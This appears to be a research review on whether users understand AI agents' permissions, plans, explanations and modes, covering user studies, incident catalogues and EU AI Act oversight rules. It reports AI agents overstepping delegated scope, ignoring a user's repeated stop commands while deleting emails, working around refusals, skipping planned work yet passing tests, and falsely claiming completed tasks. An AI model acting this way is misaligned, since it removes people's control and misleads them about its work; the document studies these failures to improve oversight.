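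Felder and colleagues then let the agents carry out all 32 plans and traced 51 commitments that the developers had added to them. The agents followed 42 of these, including 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode. In one run in ordinary plan mode, the agent stopped after the server code and skipped the planned web and mobile changes, yet the result passed every test of the required behaviour. A developer who had memorised that plan would have wrongly forecast what the agent would do. The evaluator therefore needs to mark forecasts against what the agent does, even when the user has approved a detailed plan.

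Other studies of plans have measured users' preferences and results, but not their forecasts of what the system would do. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people an Excel agent with a plan mode. Participants preferred it to the version without a plan mode, but their finished workbooks were not notably different. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people rated a robot that set and cleared a table as more transparent when they could see and edit its steps. One participant used the steps to spot where the robot had understood the task differently, which is limited evidence that a plan can correct a user's forecast before the robot acts.

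A preview also has to get the user's attention. *Foresee* (2026) tested generated previews of physical procedures, including some that showed what would happen after a mistake. Some users understood that these warnings were hypothetical and saw little reason to look at them. Even users who look may learn what would go wrong without learning how to avoid it.

### An experiment with users' own permission rules

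Users can set rules in advance instead of answering prompts one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading the person's private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the request.

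In the first of three conditions, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had allowed eight required actions in advance and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for the participant to decide. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action.

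| Condition | People | Excessive actions that went through | Required actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 5.9% | 18.0 |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 3.1% | 10.0 |
| Own rules | 35 | 148 of 245 (60.4%) | At least 2.9% | 10.9 |

The last figure for blocked actions is a minimum because it counts only the 11 required actions that "never" rules stopped.

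People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The clearest example is reading private information. Every such action in the simulated day was excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked only excessive actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

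Selection explains part of the high approval rate, since people who chose "never" did not see those prompts. But the figures in the table include everyone, so selection cannot explain why more excessive actions went through overall. Yan's data do not show why people approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already taken precautions.

Nobody's money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more relaxed. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among the 94 people who remained from the original random sample. People also sometimes welcome an action that goes beyond their request. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many may simply have thought it a good idea.

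The experiment recorded participants' decisions and not their predictions, but it suggests a good prediction question. Five of the 18 actions, including searching the inbox and changing a calendar entry, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically whatever the rules were. Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories and might reasonably have expected the assistant to ask before every action. An evaluator could ask them, "What can the assistant now do without asking you?" Ratings would not have revealed such a mistake, because participants in all three conditions reported high control, and their ratings of how well they understood each decision did not differ reliably between conditions.

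### Counting wrongly allowed and wrongly refused actions

An evaluator who counts only harmful approvals will give a perfect score to someone who refuses everything. Both kinds of mistake need a rate of their own:

Wrongly allowed = unwanted actions that went through / all unwanted actions

Wrongly refused = wanted actions that the user or a rule blocked / all wanted actions

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether users know what their actions will do. Suppose two owners each get 20 prompts to approve a deletion, and they want 16 of the deletions but not the other four. Owner A allows all 20 and is right 16 times. Owner B refuses three of the four unwanted deletions and four of the 16 wanted ones, and is right 15 times. A has the higher accuracy despite stopping none of the unwanted deletions.

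| Owner | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly refused | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 80% | 0 |
| B | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 75% | 0.50 |

Owner A has the higher accuracy without having read a word. The last column corrects this:

Discrimination = 1 − wrongly allowed − wrongly refused

The score is 0 for anyone who allows everything or refuses everything, and averages 0 for anyone who decides by coin toss. In Yan's experiment, it was 0.54 for people who approved each action, 0.51 with model review, and at most 0.37 with users' own rules.

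Discrimination gives the two mistakes equal weight, though they are seldom equally bad. If losing a wanted message for good is ten times as bad as having to repeat a refused deletion, A's mistakes have a weighted total of 40 and B's have a total of 14. The weights are a judgement, and the evaluator should publish them with the two rates so that others can apply their own.

"Unwanted" also needs a definition. Yan judged actions against the assigned task and separately recorded what participants had said they wanted. The two can conflict, and people don't always follow their stated wishes. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of 56 excessive actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds when they saw the specific case, or may have approved it without thinking.

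The consequence test can help distinguish an informed choice from a misunderstanding. If an owner correctly predicts that a permission covers the archive and grants it anyway, better wording won't change much. If they grant it believing that it covers only junk, the problem is the prompt. The test can also reveal mistaken refusals. Someone who refuses a harmless sorting rule because they think it deletes mail will keep doing the work by hand.

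### How software practitioners understand permissions

People who work with agents every day may not fully understand what they are approving. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do. Almost half of the interviewees, who discussed it at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. They understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were much less sure how the agent decided when to ask for permission.

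Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Most (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which carry more risk. Practitioners also considered whether they could reverse an action. One was wary of deletion requests and relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can roll an action back, and how.

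Several interviewees had made wrong predictions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permission, which was broader than the request. When testing "Always allow", an evaluator should therefore ask both what the assistant *may* now do and what the owner expects it to do. A large gap between the answers is a reason to narrow the permission.

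Refusing also has consequences. One practitioner turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether this approach respected the refusals. "Deny" may block one command or the whole aim, and most prompts don't show which. If the owner of the mail assistant refuses to let it delete a folder, it might move every message to the bin one by one. The consequence test should cover the refusal button by asking users, "What will it do next if you say no?"

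These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom probably have strong views about agents. They are good evidence of the kinds of misunderstanding that occur, but weaker evidence of how common each one is.

### Approving out of habit

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. To test for carelessness, an evaluator has to plant a request that a careful person would refuse.

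Anthropic reports such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt was replaced with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company published these figures to support replacing most prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a practice environment, where losing a file would not have harmed them. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful readers, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even allowing generously for these problems, a prompt gives little protection if six in seven people approve it in its most dangerous form.

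Habit also complicates the consequence test. An owner who stops to answer four questions about "Always allow" reads the prompt far more carefully than one who dismisses it between meetings, so the test measures what people can work out from the prompt when they try. To find out what they understand during ordinary use, the evaluator can let the session run normally, interrupt just after an approval, and ask what the owner has just allowed.

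Product teams should be careful about letting an assistant learn users' preferences from their approvals. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and some clicked through prompts to meet a deadline. If the mail assistant took 50 quick approvals as a settled preference and stopped asking, it would be treating the owner's tiredness as permission.

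### "You would have been accepted if"

Many people affected by an AI system never use it themselves. For example, a lender that uses one may reject an applicant and add, "You would have been accepted if you had no open debts." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a different input would have changed the output. Applicants will naturally read it as advice, but even when it is true, acting on it may not get them the loan.

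Suppose a lender scores applicants like this, with money in thousands of pounds, and accepts anyone who reaches 50:

Score = income + 2 × savings − 4 × number of open debts

| Record | Income | Savings | Open debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant today | 32 | 10 | 2 | 44 |
| The record in the explanation | 32 | 10 | 0 | 52 |
| After paying off the debts from savings | 32 | 5 | 0 | 42 |

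The explanation is correct, because the same record without debts would have passed. But the applicant has to spend £5,000 of savings to clear those debts, and ends up with a lower score than before. The explanation changes one entry and holds the rest fixed, which a person often can't do.

The advice can also fail in other ways. The applicant may have no control over the factor, such as their age. The change may take two years, by which time the lender has replaced the model or raised the pass mark. The mail assistant has the same problem. It would have kept the water bill if the subject line had not contained "offer", but the owner has no control over the water company's subject lines. The owner can tell the assistant to keep everything from that company, but that also lets in its adverts.

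To test such an explanation, the evaluator should ask applicants what they would do next, how long it would take and what else it would change. The evaluator then works out each applicant's full record after those changes, including side effects, and runs it through the model. Applicants are scored separately on whether they understood the explanation and whether their plan would work. In the example, an applicant who says "I'd pay off my debts from my savings" has understood the explanation, but the plan would fail. A comparison group that gets only the refusal would show whether the explanation improved applicants' plans.

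The experiment on wines by Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggests that people need help with this. Participants who had to flip an AI's decision by changing one attribute of a wine failed more often than they succeeded. They had to find the change themselves, which is harder than reading it in a letter, but they could make it without effort and without affecting the wine's other attributes. Someone who has been refused a loan is told what to change but has to make the change in real life, where it can be difficult and can affect other parts of their application.

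A lender can give better advice by searching for actions instead of altered records. It would list things applicants can do, estimate what else each action would change, and recommend only those that would still lead to acceptance. For this applicant, saving another £3,000 while keeping up the existing repayments would bring the score to exactly 50. The estimates could be wrong, and the lender should say how long the offer stands, but the applicant could at least act on the advice.

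### Fuller warnings or fewer prompts

If owners don't know that "Always allow" covers the archive, the obvious remedy is to add that to the prompt. This would follow Microsoft's guideline on conveying consequences, and nobody can predict an effect from a label that omits it. But each added line takes time to read, and people who face dozens of prompts a day stop reading. Whether to add the line depends mostly on how often the prompt appears.

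A rough calculation shows why:

Harmful actions stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of those that the user refuses

If the mail assistant asks before every deletion, all the harmful ones trigger a prompt, but an owner as worn down as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts would refuse only about 5% of the harmful ones. If it asks only before permanent deletions and deletions outside the junk folder, fewer harmful deletions trigger a prompt, but the owner may refuse more of them because prompts are rare and detailed. With invented figures, 60% of harmful deletions might trigger a prompt and the owner might refuse 40% of those, which would stop 24% of all harmful deletions. This second design is acceptable only if the owner can recover whatever the assistant deletes without asking.

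Selective prompting depends on software that can identify serious actions. One approach is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but warns that it works only if someone has set the boundary correctly. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel. Yan also suggests turning repeated decisions into narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, as long as the user confirms each rule.

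A system can also ask less often by asking users to approve whole plans. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may be reading plans more closely, or they may find more in a plan that they want to change. Even when asked about plans, users can still be inattentive. Five of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed before building Waypoint had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check or reverse the work later.

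"Always allow" should carry the full warning under almost any of these schemes, because the owner sees it only once and some of the actions it permits can't be undone. For routine prompts, a team can choose between short and full wording by randomly assigning owners to one or the other, and including a harmful request at the first prompt for some owners and at the fiftieth for others. The team would record owners' forecasts, both kinds of mistake and the time taken. If the full wording helps at the first prompt but makes no difference by the fiftieth, the team should reduce the number of prompts before adding more warning text.

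## What users do in practice, in experiments and in released products

To find out whether people use what they know about a system, evaluators have to watch them while they are focused on something else. Aviation and driving researchers have done this the longest, because pilots and drivers have worked with automation for decades.

### Mode confusion

Many automated systems have modes, settings that change what the same input does. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* classes this as a joint breakdown of person and system. The person has lost track of the mode, but the error is only possible because the system responds differently to the same input in different modes.

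The mail assistant has two modes, although its screens don't name them. Before the owner presses "Always allow", the assistant responds to "clear out the old newsletters" with a prompt that the owner can check. Three weeks after the owner presses it, the assistant responds to the same instruction by deleting the newsletters at once. An owner who has forgotten pressing the button will make a mode error, even if they understood what it did when they pressed it.

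Pilots who reported incidents with automated cockpits wanted to know what the automation was doing, what it would do next and how they had got into the current mode. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied such problems in a report for NASA that includes an experiment on pilots' mental models of the flight management system, the computer that handles much of the navigation.

For drivers, mode confusion means believing that the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, the experimenter asked a Tesla driver to turn Autopilot back on, and the driver answered, "I thought it was on." A status display doesn't always prevent this. In the *Adaptive automation* experiment, a bar on the dashboard showed whether the car was driving itself, but drivers who were busy changing a CD found it hard to tell.

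*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* divides mode awareness into knowledge of how the automation works and awareness of its current state. Questionnaires and prediction tests mostly measure the first. The state can change while the user is looking elsewhere, so the evaluator has to measure awareness of it during the task. An inspector can at least check whether the interface shows the state. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration (2025)* recommends permanently displaying the current mode and the conditions under which the system will switch to another. The mail assistant could meet the first part of this recommendation with a line at the top of the mailbox, such as "Deleting without asking".

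### Pausing the task to ask

The best-tested way to measure what people know during a task is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The evaluator freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, hides the displays and asks what the participant has perceived, what they think it means and what they expect to happen next. The evaluator scores the answers against what was actually happening in the simulation.

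*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a typical use of freezes in a flight simulator. Participants answered 38 questions over six freezes. They turned to their right to write their answers so that they could not see the instruments.

The method would suit the mail assistant because pausing it in a test mailbox endangers nobody. The evaluator could freeze the assistant while it works through a backlog, blank the screen, and take the right answers from the assistant's log.

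| Level | Question for the owner | Answer in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which folder is the assistant working in? | The archive |
| Comprehension | Does it need your permission for the next deletion? | No, because you pressed "Always allow" |
| Projection | What will it do when it finishes this folder? | Empty the bin |

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 systematic reviews of such methods. One analysis it cites covered 152 studies in which researchers expected two conditions, such as two displays, to produce different levels of awareness. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as its designers intended. Studies that confirm researchers' expectations may be easier to publish, so the true rates could be lower. These rates describe comparisons between groups, and the evidence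 on whether SAGAT scores individuals consistently is mixed.

Users' ratings of their own awareness had little relation to their SAGAT scores. A researcher cited by Moens and colleagues says such ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. They can also depend on the outcome, since people who did well tend to conclude that they knew what was happening.

Evaluators can instead ask questions while the task continues. This method detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and in 6 of 15 studies it harmed performance or added to the workload. None of 11 studies found these problems with SAGAT, which freezes the task to ask questions, though some reviews consider the freezes intrusive. With either method, the first question makes people more alert, so an evaluator who wants to know how attentive owners normally are should report the answers from the first freeze separately.

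### Scoring reliance

Reliance is whether a user follows, checks or overrides what the system says or does. When a system gives advice, the evaluator needs two rates:

Right advice followed = right recommendations the user accepted / all right recommendations

Wrong advice rejected = wrong recommendations the user refused / all wrong recommendations

As with permission prompts, both rates are needed, because someone who always gives the same answer could score well on one of them. A good assistant may make few mistakes in an hour, so experimenters have to plant enough wrong recommendations to measure the second rate.

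Some advice is a number, and users can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice from the user's first answer u₁, the system's recommendation m and the user's final answer u₂:

Weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Suppose an owner plans to keep receipts for 24 months, the assistant recommends 12, and the owner settles on 15. The owner has moved 9 of the 12 months toward the recommendation, so the weight is 9/12, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the owner ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Which is better depends on whether 12 months was sound advice.

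The first answer matters because people can agree with a system without relying on it. An owner who had already decided on 12 months would give the same figure as the assistant without having been influenced by it.

### A clearer model whose mistakes were harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether understanding a system helps people notice when it goes wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

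The model predicted apartment prices from either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants could see the number by which it multiplied each feature, while others saw only its prediction. For ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same predictions, so the versions could affect people's answers only through their presentation. Participants first guessed what the model would predict (a test of forward simulation), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

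In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its advice any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the advice more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

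Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. Two further experiments support this. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its workings were better at correcting mistakes than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared.

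The finding is based on very few unusual apartments, and a visible formula is a different kind of explanation from a sentence about why an email went to junk. Still, it shows that evaluators can't assume users who predict a system's output well will also catch its errors. A mail assistant that lists five scores beside every deletion might help its owner predict the usual deletions but distract them from the one tax letter it deleted by mistake. Labeling that letter "first message from this sender" could do more to help the owner notice the error.

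### An easier test that gave a different answer

Prediction tests also make people study the explanation, which they may not do when making their own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's answers with making decisions with its help. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The simulated AI answered correctly three times in four.

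In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people made their own decisions, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation: pictures of similar meals, and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
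| Preferred by people who predicted | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people who decided | 37% | 63% |

A team that ran only the prediction test would have found no difference in accuracy and chosen the similar meals because people liked them. If it had relied instead on the preferences of people making real decisions, it would have chosen the ingredient lists, which made people worse at spotting the AI's errors. The team would not have seen this problem in overall accuracy, which averages about 74% and 73% for the two formats when the AI makes three right recommendations for every wrong one.

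Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The evidence that prediction tests mislead is strongest for preferences, which reversed. On accuracy, the prediction test failed to detect a difference but did not show one in the opposite direction.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction test. The researchers suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more closely, though the group was small and mostly graduate students, so it may have differed in other ways. An evaluator who wants to know how owners normally treat the assistant's advice should let them work in silence and interview them afterwards.

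Later work has looked at when people check an AI's advice. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which making people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, although participants preferred less demanding designs that helped them less. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. When checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, people accept the answer. This fits the older results, because a formula with eight features is much harder to check than a warning about an odd apartment.

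### Following an agent step by step

An agent may take dozens of steps for the user to check. After the small test in which users hesitated to correct a spreadsheet agent, Sabouri and colleagues built a fuller version called Pista. It shows the formula behind each step, answers questions about it and lets the user change that step alone. If a change affects later steps, Pista creates a second version of the work and keeps the original, so the user can compare them.

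Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and another with a plain agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Measure | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Participants could say significantly more about what the agent had done and why, but task success was almost the same. The score for their explanations counts points such as naming a formula or describing a mechanism, so it measures completeness more than correctness. The problems found include some that the tool flagged, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference in problems found.

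Fifteen of the 16 used the second versions, typically three times in a session, which may be the most informative result for an evaluator. Users who can't predict the effect of a change will apparently try it if they can undo it. A team could therefore make a control safer by making it reversible, without first teaching anyone what it does. The owner can't undo mail that the assistant has already sent, so in that case they still have to know the effect in advance.

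One participant trusted Pista more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. The checks already done may have justified this, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because it did not score how people treated the agent's right and wrong steps separately.

### Two catalogues of failures

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, and participants don't lose their own files. Two research teams have used public records to study what goes wrong outside the laboratory.

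| | Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two public databases of AI incidents | Eight Reddit communities |
| Records at the start | 3,754 | 163,487 posts |
| Failures classified | 695 incidents | 6,623 reports in 4,367 posts |
| Period | 2016 to 2026 | January 2025 to June 2026 |
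| Categories | 12 | 23 |
| What the source favours | Severe cases that reached the press | Coding, and experiences worth complaining about |

In the largest category of the incident study, with 261 of the 695 cases, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another 38 cases, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. The categories can overlap, and Wang and colleagues use the term "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots and smart speakers.

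Reddit users complained most often about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4% of reports) and agents that ignored explicit instructions (13.0%). Another 10.3% of reports were about agents that claimed to have done things they had not done. A user who believes such a claim will misunderstand the system through no fault of their own.

None of these figures is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Mittal and colleagues show how far users' complaints can differ from their experience. They asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read short scenarios, each of the 23 categories was familiar from experience to at least one of them. Excessive flattery had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody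 had mentioned it unprompted. Neither the unprompted answers nor the number of Reddit reports matched how common each failure was among participants.

Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will under-represent those failures. The owner of the mail assistant will complain about a prompt that keeps coming back, but not about an invoice they never knew had arrived.

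### When people misread what an action would do

In 2025, users of Meta's AI app published private conversations in its public "Discover" feed. The posts included medical questions, legal worries and audio recordings. Wang and colleagues list this among cases where users could not see what the system was doing. Meta said chats stayed private unless people chose to post them, and it added a warning to the posting screen.

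OpenAI had a similar problem that summer. People who created a link to a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it, and some very personal conversations appeared in Google's results. OpenAI removed the option, saying it made accidental sharing too easy.

Both features required a deliberate action, so a log would have recorded consent in every case. Some people surely meant to publish, but it is hard to believe that everyone who posted a medical question under their own name did, and the two companies' changes suggest that they thought so too. The ChatGPT box stated its effect in advance, but someone who wants to send a link to one friend may assume that "share" means only that and treat the rest of the screen as detail. A laboratory test with an invented conversation could easily miss this misunderstanding, because participants would have nothing to hide.

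People can also misjudge an action that restricts access. Owners of more than 20,000 repositories on GitHub, a site for storing code, made them private or deleted them, but Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve stored copies of their contents. The owners had good reason to think that "private" also applied to Copilot. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to check what a control does in other products, because the screen containing the button may accurately describe only what happens in its own product.

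### What logs and incident reports leave out

Incident reports cover harms that researchers could not ethically cause in an experiment, including harm to people who never used the system. One agent, while testing what it could do, removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not restore their place. Reports also cover habits that take months to form. But Wang and colleagues found that neither incident database records how many steps an agent took after the last human input, whether it should have stopped for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without those details, readers often cannot tell what the user could have known.

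A provider's own logs can supply much of this information, and they also show how often nothing went wrong. Suppose 10,000 owners press "Always allow" and 600 (6%) withdraw the permission within an hour. If only 1% reverse other settings that quickly, the button probably surprises people. The provider can then ask some of the 600 what they had expected. It should also ask some of the other 9,400, who may be content or may not have noticed anything yet.

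### Why conduct is not proof of understanding

Moens and colleagues reject using performance as a measure of awareness because too many other things affect performance. Real incidents support this. In one, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta employee's Gmail messages. She saw what was happening and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She had reasonably expected her command to work, so counting this as a user's mistake would hide a fault in the product.

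The cause of over-reliance can also remain uncertain. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control (2026)* notes that most driving automation on sale requires continuous supervision, and that over-reliance makes drivers less vigilant. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who died when his car, on Autopilot, drove under a lorry. In 37 minutes with the system on, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He may have believed that the car could handle any hazard, or he may equally have known its limits and grown careless after months without trouble. A clearer manual might have helped in the first case but probably not in the second.

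Correct actions are just as ambiguous. An owner may refuse a dangerous request because they understood it, because they refuse everything, or because they pressed the wrong button. An evaluator can distinguish these reasons by asking questions right after the choice. Suppose 100 owners who want to keep their archive choose between "Allow once" and "Always allow", and the evaluator immediately asks each owner which folders "Always allow" covers.

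| | Chose "Allow once" | Chose "Always allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that it covers the archive | 30 | 10 |
| Did not know | 15 | 45 |

From behavior alone, the evaluator would conclude that 45 owners understood the button, close to the true figure of 40. But the evaluator would misjudge 25 owners: the 15 who were cautious without knowing why they should be, and the 10 who understood the button but pressed it anyway.

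## What laws and regulators accept as proof

For some products, a regulator rather than the evaluator decides what evidence is enough. The EU's AI Act mainly lists what a company must provide to the people who use or oversee its system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and medicines, often expects a company to show that people can use its product safely.

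### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and education, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One person's mail assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a version sold to employers for filtering job applications probably would be. Under the Act, the company that makes this hiring tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

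Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text, which requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and any changes the provider has already planned. An inspector can check most of this by reading the instructions, but comprehensibility depends on the reader, and the article doesn't prescribe a way to test it. The article also doesn't provide job applicants with any information, because the instructions go to the employer.

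The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to requiring understanding. Under it, the people who oversee the system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. An evaluator could test nearly all of these abilities with tasks.

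Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a rejected job applicant, for example, can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

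The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A regulator could test that by giving applicants an explanation that relies on a wrong fact about them and seeing whether they notice. The article itself requires neither such a test nor advice on what to change, so a lender could apparently comply without warning an applicant that paying off debts from savings would lower their score.

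### When the rules apply

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the supporting standards were late.

| Provision | Applies from | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Systems already on the market generally escape unless their design changes significantly |
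| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The Commission can limit these duties where product law protects people at least as well |
| Article 86 | Apparently 2 August 2026 | The rules that classify systems as high-risk start later |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both later dates but doesn't mention Article 86. Under Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where it names another date, so Article 86 applies from then. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same date before the amendments. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the classification rules for those start in December 2027, so it is unclear whether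 a rejected applicant could rely on it before then.

If regulators didn't treat a replacement model as a significant design change, the exemption for existing systems could let employers keep using a hiring tool that no longer behaved as its overseers had learned to expect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### What the European standards ask for

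European standards bodies are turning the Act's general wording into technical specifications. Providers will be able to use these harmonised standards to help show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on transparency and human oversight as still under development.

The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that the drafters want more than a warning in the manual. The clause's title doesn't show whether the test has to involve the people who will oversee the system. The clauses on interpreting outputs cover support and training material, and none of the headings mentions a test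 of whether overseers understand what they have read. Providers can therefore expect to have to produce documents, but it isn't yet clear whether they will have to test users.

### Whether a warning is enough

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this requirement means nothing unless someone assesses whether the measures worked. They therefore reject the idea that a provider can comply just with a notice such as "People tend to rely too much on AI."

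Their reading fits the purpose of the article, but providers could dispute it because of the word "enabled". Lawmakers have also been reluctant to demand results elsewhere in the Act. When the European Union amended the separate duty on AI literacy, it specified that companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. That amendment doesn't settle what Article 14 means, but providers would probably cite it.

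Even on the stricter reading, a violation would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't show that an overseer was biased towards the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it too costly to re-create the work as an experiment after something goes wrong, and expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers and how quickly the overseers made decisions, since someone who approved sixty rejections in two minutes can't have read many of the applications.

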